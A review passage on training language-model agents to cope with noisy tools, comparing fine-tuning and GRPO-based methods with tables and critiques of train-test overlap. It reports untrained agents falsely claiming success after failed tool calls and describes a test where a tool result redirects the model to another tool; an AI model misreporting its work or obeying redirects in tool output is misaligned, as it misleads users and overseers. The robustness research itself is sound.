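Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, set out to avoid the overlap between training and test noise. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples of location searches and calculations, then used four difficult tests:

- In Semantic Trap, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now forbids its use.
- In Tool Redirection, a tool's result tells the model to use a different tool.
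- In Logic Inversion, the model has to call two tools in the opposite order from training.
- In Fatal Error, a necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the model should say that it can't complete the task.

They then replaced 30% of the training data with perturbed examples of three kinds, first separately and then together. The first three columns show the change in accuracy compared with clean tasks, in percentage points, and the last shows how often the model correctly declined:

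| Perturbed training examples | Semantic Trap | Tool Redirection | Logic Inversion | Fatal Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Rewritten names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| Unexpected tool feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Unrecoverable errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Lv and colleagues say that training included none of the patterns of variation used in the tests, but this is hard to accept for two of the three kinds. Their examples of unexpected feedback include redirection to another tool, and their unrecoverable errors are fatal errors with no alternative tool. The near-perfect scores on the matching tests are another case of testing a model on the kind of noise it was trained on.

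The rewritten names and descriptions are a better test of transfer. Another model paraphrased them and added meaningless characters, without information about the tests. Neither change resembles a description that forbids a tool's use, yet after fine-tuning the loss in Semantic Trap shrank from 50 points to 15, and the loss in Logic Inversion from 28 to 11. The model had apparently learned to read definitions more carefully, at least in this narrow set of tasks.

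The fine-tuned model had not learned much about handling bad tool results. Training on rewritten definitions recovered only 11 of the 45 points lost in Tool Redirection and had almost no effect on Fatal Error. This gap is serious because current models seem to have more trouble with noisy results than with noisy definitions. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models averaged 0.918 with noise in the tool definitions and 0.455 with noise in the results.

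Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) show in *One Task, Many Interfaces* how far training can generalize across names. They started with AgentLM-7B, which had learned from recorded runs to shop on a simulated website called WebShop. WebShop has two actions, `search` and `click`. Renaming these `find` and `press` cut the model's average reward from 78.9 to 5.5, although the new names mean the same thing.

They retrained it with neutral names such as `function_01`, using the original model as the source of correct behaviour. They also added a penalty for making different choices when only the names change. For a response $y$ with $n$ decisions to a prompt $x$, the penalty is:

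$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_{<t})\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the same prompt and response with new names, $y_{<t}$ is the response before decision $t$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each action. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model gives the same probabilities under both sets of names. If the model would search with 90% probability under one set of names and 40% under another, the penalty pushes the 40% towards 90%. Ordinary training on varied names scores each version separately, so it doesn't make this comparison.

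After retraining on neutral tool names, the model earned a reward of 76.0 with `find` and `press`, which were not among those names. But when the researchers swapped the original names, so that `search` clicked and `click` searched, its reward was zero, the same as before retraining. The model had learned to handle unfamiliar names, but it still used familiar names according to their usual meanings, even when those meanings were wrong.

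Tajdini and colleagues therefore keep the neutral names in use after training, and software converts between them and the real names, as in PA-Tool. With this arrangement, the retrained model scored 81.0, compared with 75.7 for the original model. Neutral names prevent false names from misleading the model, but they also remove any help from good names. On cases from the Berkeley leaderboard, neutral names lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model without the extra training, from 84.2% to 82.0%.

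## Reinforcement learning in noisy environments

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model writes its own calls during training, so a noisy environment gives it direct practice with noise. Two groups tested this in 2026. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on noisy single calls. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues trained larger models on long tasks with a method called NoisyAgent. Both methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024.

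### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

The model makes several attempts at the same request, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

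Suppose a model makes four attempts at the request for the current weather in New York. The scale here is the one Zhou and colleagues used, with up to 1 point for a readable format and up to 3 for the right tool and parameters. The rewards themselves are an illustration:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather`, location "New York" | 4 | +1.26 |
| `get_weather`, location "York" | 3 | +0.63 |
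| `get_forecast`, location "New York" | 1 | −0.63 |
| Unreadable call | 0 | −1.26 |

The mean score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The call for York is wrong, but it scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely. As the model improves, training would make the same call less likely. If the other three attempts all scored 4, for example, the call for York would have an advantage of −1.73.

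When all the attempts at a request get the same reward, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the request. This limits how much noise is useful. If noise cuts the chance of success to 10%, four attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time. The model also learns nothing from clean requests that it always gets right.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt, and let $\hat{A}$ be the attempt's advantage. Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts:

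$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% brings no further benefit until the model makes new attempts.

### Domain randomization

Engineers often train robots in simulators, which never match the real world exactly. A robot that has practised with only one level of friction may fail on a slippery floor. Domain randomization means randomly varying properties of the simulator during training, such as textures, masses, friction and sensor noise, so that real conditions are more likely to resemble something the robot has practised with.

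Zhou and colleagues trace the method to robotics papers from 2017 onwards. Josh Tobin and colleagues wrote one on transferring neural networks from simulation to the real world, and Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine wrote another on flying in the real world after training without any real images. In later versions, engineers widened the range of variation as the robot improved, as OpenAI did in 2019 with a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube.

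In tool calling, the clean benchmark corresponds to the simulator, misspelled requests to sensor noise, lookalike tools to physical clutter, and failed calls to unexpected dynamics. But Zhou and colleagues' training data varied much less than a randomized simulator's would. A simulator can draw new values for every run, whereas they perturbed each example once and made three training passes over the same examples. With 3,905 examples and 16 types of perturbation, there were only about 244 different examples for each type.

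### What ToolRL-DR improved

Zhou and colleagues started from ToolRL, a published recipe that uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 clean examples. They changed only the training data. They trained one new model, ToolRL-DR-Full, entirely on perturbed examples and another, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, on roughly equal numbers of clean and perturbed examples.

Zhou and colleagues trained with 16 of the 22 perturbation types in their benchmark, AgentRobustBench. The other six are runtime errors, which appear only after the model has made a call, so including them would have required a program that runs tools during training. They also left out the runtime errors to test whether training on other noise would help a model recover from errors it had never seen.

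| | ToolRL (clean data) | ToolRL-DR-Mixed | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on all perturbed cases (%) | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Drop: rewording (points) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop: lookalike tools (points) | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Drop: misleading metadata (points) | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Drop: runtime errors (points) | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

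The score of 46.3% with perturbations is within two points of the scores of three tool-calling models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy without perturbations hardly changed. The smaller drops for metadata and runtime errors are statistically significant.

Performance on lookalike tools did not improve, although six of the 16 training types were lookalikes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model this small lacks the capacity to tell the tools apart. The tool lists may also contribute, because in one type the added tool has the same name and description as the right one and differs only in its parameters, which gives any model little information for choosing between them.

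Perturbing half of the training data worked almost as well as perturbing all of it. The mixed model's drop was between those of the other two models for metadata but was the largest of the three for rewording, where all three drops are small enough to be chance. Zhou and colleagues say that the mixed model falls between the other two on both, and they see a dose response in which more noise in training leads to smaller drops.

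The comparison with clean training is limited because Zhou and colleagues used the clean model that ToolRL's developers released instead of training their own, and because each method has only one trained model. Reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated, so some of the gap may be variation between runs. The clean data may also contain some noise, because part of it comes from Hammer, whose developers replaced tool names with random strings in some examples.

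### Learning about noise or learning the benchmark's rules

ToolRL-DR's advantage on misleading metadata is larger without the two abbreviated-name types, whose answer keys are doubtful. Average accuracy on the other four types rose from 27.5% with clean training to 44.1% with noisy training.

Most of this gain came from cases where the wrong tool's name ended in a suffix like `_Budget` or `_Fast`. Accuracy rose by 23 points on those cases and by 10 points on cases where the wrong tool had a neutral suffix such as `_1`. After noisy training, the model did about equally well on both, so it was much less likely to choose a tool just because its name suggested a low price or a quick response.

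It may have learned this by reading the definitions more carefully. Because the same rules produced the noise in training and testing, it may also have learned that the tool with an added ending is always wrong. That habit would be useless in a product where `search_fast` is the better tool.

To separate these explanations, Zhou and colleagues trained two more models on equal amounts of data. One had only rewording and lookalike tools in its training examples, and the other had misleading metadata as well. These are their scores on the metadata cases:

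| Noise in training | Accuracy on metadata cases (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ToolRL) | 18.8 |
| Rewording and lookalike tools | 23.0 |
| Rewording, lookalike tools and metadata | 30.3 |

Training with other kinds of noise added 4.2 points, and including the kind used in the test added another 7.3. Some skill seems to transfer between kinds of noise, but nearly two-thirds of the total gain required training with the tested kind. Zhou and colleagues give a range of 1.6 to 6.8 for the 4.2-point gain, which is probably too narrow because many of the 696 cases are variants of the same request.

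### More retries after an error

ToolRL-DR-Full handled runtime errors better without having trained on any. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. Their failure counts allow a direct comparison over the 1,194 runtime-error cases:

| The model's next response | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No usable call | 380 | 240 |

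Noisy training reduced responses without a call by 140, while correct calls rose by 106 and wrong calls by 34. These changes fit the explanation that noisy training makes a model more persistent, but they don't show why practice with misspelled requests and confusing tool lists would have that effect. Nobody has tested that link separately.

Retrying after an error is also not always sensible. Of the 106 additional correct calls, 46 came after a refused login or a rate-limit error, where retrying immediately is seldom sensible. The other 60 came after timeouts, server errors and faulty responses, where retrying makes more sense.

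Zhou and colleagues also tested a supervised version of ToolRL, which learned from clean examples instead of its own attempts. Its clean score was 59.8%, but it lost 57.7 points under runtime errors, making the correct call after an error in only 25 of the 1,194 cases. Its other drops were ordinary, so the training seems to have damaged specifically its ability to recover from errors, probably because its examples ended with a correct call and never included a second attempt.

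The supervised model's drop was about one and a half times the 39.6 points that LoopTool-32B lost, so the paper overstates the difference when it describes the drop as roughly twice that of any model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper treats the result as an argument for training on a model's own attempts, but it may equally be an argument for better supervised examples.

### Supervised training on recovery from failed calls

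Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, tried the supervised alternative. They took recorded runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, and inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed results. GPT-5 then rewrote each run from the point of failure to include a sensible recovery. The researchers used more than 50,000 of these examples to fine-tune four open models with LoRA, and gave extra weight to the tokens that describe the recovery:

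$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss for the recovery steps alone, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

PALADIN has a second part that operates when the agent is in use. The software compares each error with a collection of more than 55 known failures, finds the most similar one and applies its recorded remedy. Removing this part shows how much the training achieved alone. The measure is the share of failures from which the agent recovered:

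| Recovery rate (%) | Untrained | Training only | Training and stored remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

On average, training added 33 points and the stored remedies added another 24. Supervised learning can evidently teach recovery if the examples include it. A comparison model trained on successful ToolBench runs recovered from 42% of failures on average, compared with 33% for the untrained models, so clean supervised training doesn't always destroy the ability to recover.

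PALADIN also reduced false claims of success. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B claimed success in about 82% of the failures, and the full system did so in about 19%. A false confirmation can be worse for a user than an admission that the tool isn't working.

These rates are probably too favourable. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries that the model was trained to imitate. It also simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies, which gives the model an advantage. Vuddanti and colleagues also report strong results on errors that were absent from training, but the figures they give for those errors match their main results, so it isn't clear that the figures come from a separate test.

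### NoisyAgent's mixture of clean and noisy attempts

ToolRL-DR trained on single calls, while NoisyAgent trains the model on whole tasks with a simulated user and simulated tools, so the model can get a bad result partway through a task and have to decide what to do next. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, adds the noise by making the user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and by changing some tool results into errors or into answers that are incomplete, false or padded with irrelevant detail.

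Chen and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training of this kind:

1. **Mixed attempts.** The model makes dozens of attempts at each task. Some take place in a clean environment and some in a noisy one, with noise in at most half.
2. **Separate normalization.** The program calculates advantages for the clean attempts and the noisy attempts separately.
3. **A rising noise schedule.** Training begins without noise. When the success rate in the noisy attempts comes within a set distance of the clean rate (5 percentage points), the program increases both the difficulty of the noise and the share of noisy attempts.

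An example with eight attempts shows why separate normalization matters. Suppose the model succeeds in three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones, and each success earns a reward of 1:

| | Success, clean | Failure, clean | Success, noisy | Failure, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, one group of eight | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Advantage, two groups of four | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

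When all attempts are in a single group, an easy success counts as much as a hard one, and the noisy attempts are mostly penalized for failing under harder conditions. Using separate groups makes the one success under noise the strongest positive signal, with little penalty for the failures around it.

A weakness of the schedule is its dependence on a gap in percentage points. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed only 1.75% of VitaBench's travel tasks in clean conditions, so the gap on those tasks could not have exceeded 1.75 points. A schedule based on them alone would have kept adding noise even if the model had failed every noisy attempt.

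### Which parts of NoisyAgent mattered

Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on 100 food-delivery tasks from VitaBench. For the noisy scores they used the version of these tasks in AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark of long tasks with added noise. The drops and retention figures are calculated from their results:

| Training | Success with noise (%) | Success without noise (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
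|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent | 21.50 | 22.25 | 0.75 | 97 |
| Fixed noise level | 20.00 | 21.50 | 1.50 | 93 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 | 5.25 | 75 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 | 1.50 | 90 |
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 | 2.00 | 85 |

Training with noise in every attempt worked worse than training without noise. The resulting model scored barely higher than the untrained one, even on clean tasks. Its score dropped little under noise (90% retention) only because it had learned so little.

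Chen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled noise destabilizes training. A simpler possibility is that GRPO's rewards contain little information when nearly every attempt at a hard task fails. The lack of clean attempts may also have kept the schedule from working, since it compares clean and noisy success rates.

ToolRL-DR-Full did well after training only on noisy examples, which seems to contradict this result, but its task was much easier. The starting model already got 61% of clean single calls right, and the scoring rule gave partial credit, so the attempts in a group would often have had different rewards. Clean attempts probably matter more when success is rare and the reward depends on completing the whole task.

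The rising schedule scored only 1.5 points higher under noise than a fixed noise level, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixing in clean attempts had a much larger effect. A developer with limited time could reasonably start by adding a fixed level of noise to half of the attempts.

The advantage over clean training is better established. In this one test the difference is 5.5 points, about the most that chance would readily produce with 100 tasks and four attempts at each. But Chen and colleagues trained two model sizes and tested them in six areas, and noisy training gave the higher score under noise in all 12 comparisons. It also gave the higher score without noise in all 12, by 0.5 to 3 points. These gains are small, but there is no sign that noisy training made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

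### How the trained agent behaved

NoisyAgent's model succeeded with fewer tool calls. On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 13.9 calls before training, 13.7 after clean training and 11.4 after noisy training. Its replies became about twice as long on both clean and noisy tasks. This differs from the persistence in ToolRL-DR, perhaps because an agent in a long task can waste many calls on a faulty tool, whereas AgentRobustBench allows only one retry.

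In one retail task, a user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. Some tool calls failed and some results had corrupted fields. The untrained model found both orders and got the user's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and never submitted the returns. The model trained with noise submitted both returns as soon as the user confirmed.

Chen and colleagues found 23 retail tasks in which the noise-trained model succeeded and the untrained one failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but didn't take the final action. This helps show how agents fail, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise in training. Training without noise might have fixed many of the same failures, and Chen and colleagues don't give the equivalent count for the model trained that way.

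### Overlap between training and test noise

NoisyAgent's training noise closely resembles its test noise. AgentNoiseBench uses the same kinds of unclear requests and faulty results, and several researchers worked on both. Like RoTTuning's results for corrupted names, NoisyAgent's show that a model can learn to handle a known kind of noise, but they are weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar noise.

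The training and test tasks may also overlap. In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe training on artificially generated tasks, but in the appendix on training data they say they trained on tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks that all their tests are based on. If the appendix is right and they didn't exclude the test tasks from training, every trained model's scores are too high. The comparison between clean and noisy training would be less affected, because both models would have had the same advantage.

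*Agent-Reflex* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to teach agents to reflect on their actions. It also discusses why AgentNoiseBench lies outside its training distribution.

### Noisy training at production scale

Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, has used noisy training for a very large open model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model, which has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for any one token. Meituan also employs some of the researchers behind NoisyAgent.

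Its engineers built a program that generates practice environments, each with its own tools and databases, and trained the model in more than 10,000 of them across over 20 subject areas. They studied the noise that occurs in real use, added several types and levels of it to the environments, and made it more complex as training progressed. This gradual increase is the same basic approach as NoisyAgent's schedule, on a much larger scale.

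Meituan says that training with noise made LongCat substantially more robust. The model's scores on standard benchmarks, such as 88.2% on τ²-Bench, can't confirm this, because they also reflect its size, its other training data and the variety of its training environments. LongCat does show that noisy training is practical for a model of its size.

The computing time needed for training depends mainly on whether the model practises single calls or whole tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained each ToolRL-DR model in just over nine hours on two workstation graphics processors. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of NoisyAgent took three to five days on 32 data-centre processors, which is at least 120 times as many processor-hours.

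### Added robustness or a prevented loss?

So far the main comparison has been between noisy and clean training. If clean training itself makes a model more fragile, noisy training could win that comparison merely by avoiding the damage. The untrained models help to distinguish the two cases. All the retention figures below are calculated from the published scores, as are the drops for the two averages:

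| | Drop before training (points) | After clean training | After noisy training | Retention before training (%) | After clean training | After noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, metadata | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 | 27 | 29 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, runtime errors | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 | 61 | 51 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail tasks | 11.19 | 14.69 | 11.19 | 68 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of six areas | 4.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 77 | 77 | 86 |
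| Qwen3-32B, average of six areas | 7.2 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 75 | 76 | 85 |

Noisy training cut the performance drop from misleading metadata by about 12 points, whereas clean training left it almost unchanged. The training and test cases followed the same rules, so it is uncertain how much of this robustness would carry over to metadata constructed differently.

For runtime errors, noisy training mostly avoided the loss of robustness that came with clean training. The errors lowered accuracy by 23.7 points in the untrained 3B model, 31.5 points after clean training, and 23.1 points after noisy training. Zhou and colleagues say that ToolRL-DR closes about 27% of the runtime gap, but this holds only relative to the clean-trained model. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% before training and 41.2% after noisy training, a gain that could be due to chance.

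NoisyAgent is harder to classify because the two measures give different results. The drop on retail tasks was 11.19 points before training, 14.69 after clean training and 11.19 after noisy training, so by that measure noisy training only undid the harm from clean training. Measured by retention, clean training did no harm and noisy training brought a real improvement.

Retention is a better measure here than the absolute drop, because training also raised the model's success rate without noise. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 35.3% of retail tasks without noise and 24.1% with it, a loss of about a third of its successes. After clean training, the rates were 46.5% and 31.8%, again a loss of about a third. The absolute drop grew only because the model had more successes to lose. After noisy training, the rates were 47.6% and 36.4%, a loss of less than a quarter.

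The runtime result for the 3B model is different, because accuracy after an error actually fell during clean training, from 37.1% to 32.3%. AgentRobustBench includes two more models with ToolRL's clean training, along with their untrained versions, and both show the same pattern:

| | Clean accuracy before → after ToolRL (%) | Accuracy after a runtime error, before → after (%) | Retention, before → after (%) |
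|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3 → 70.4 | 36.8 → 32.5 | 64 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8 → 63.8 | 37.1 → 32.3 | 61 → 51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8 → 62.8 | 34.3 → 33.2 | 66 → 53 |

All three models became better at clean calls and slightly worse at recovering from errors. Any single drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but retention fell consistently, which suggests that this kind of training does weaken error recovery. ToolRL rewards correct calls, and its training examples contain no runtime errors, so the model gets no practice at responding when a correct call fails.

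Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. MUA-RL, which trains models in whole conversations with simulated users, produced models with smaller runtime drops than the corresponding Qwen3 models at all three sizes, and retention didn't fall in the models that NoisyAgent trained without noise. The effect therefore seems to come from training on isolated calls. Anyone who trains a model on isolated calls should test its recovery from errors before and after, because its clean score can rise while its recovery gets worse.
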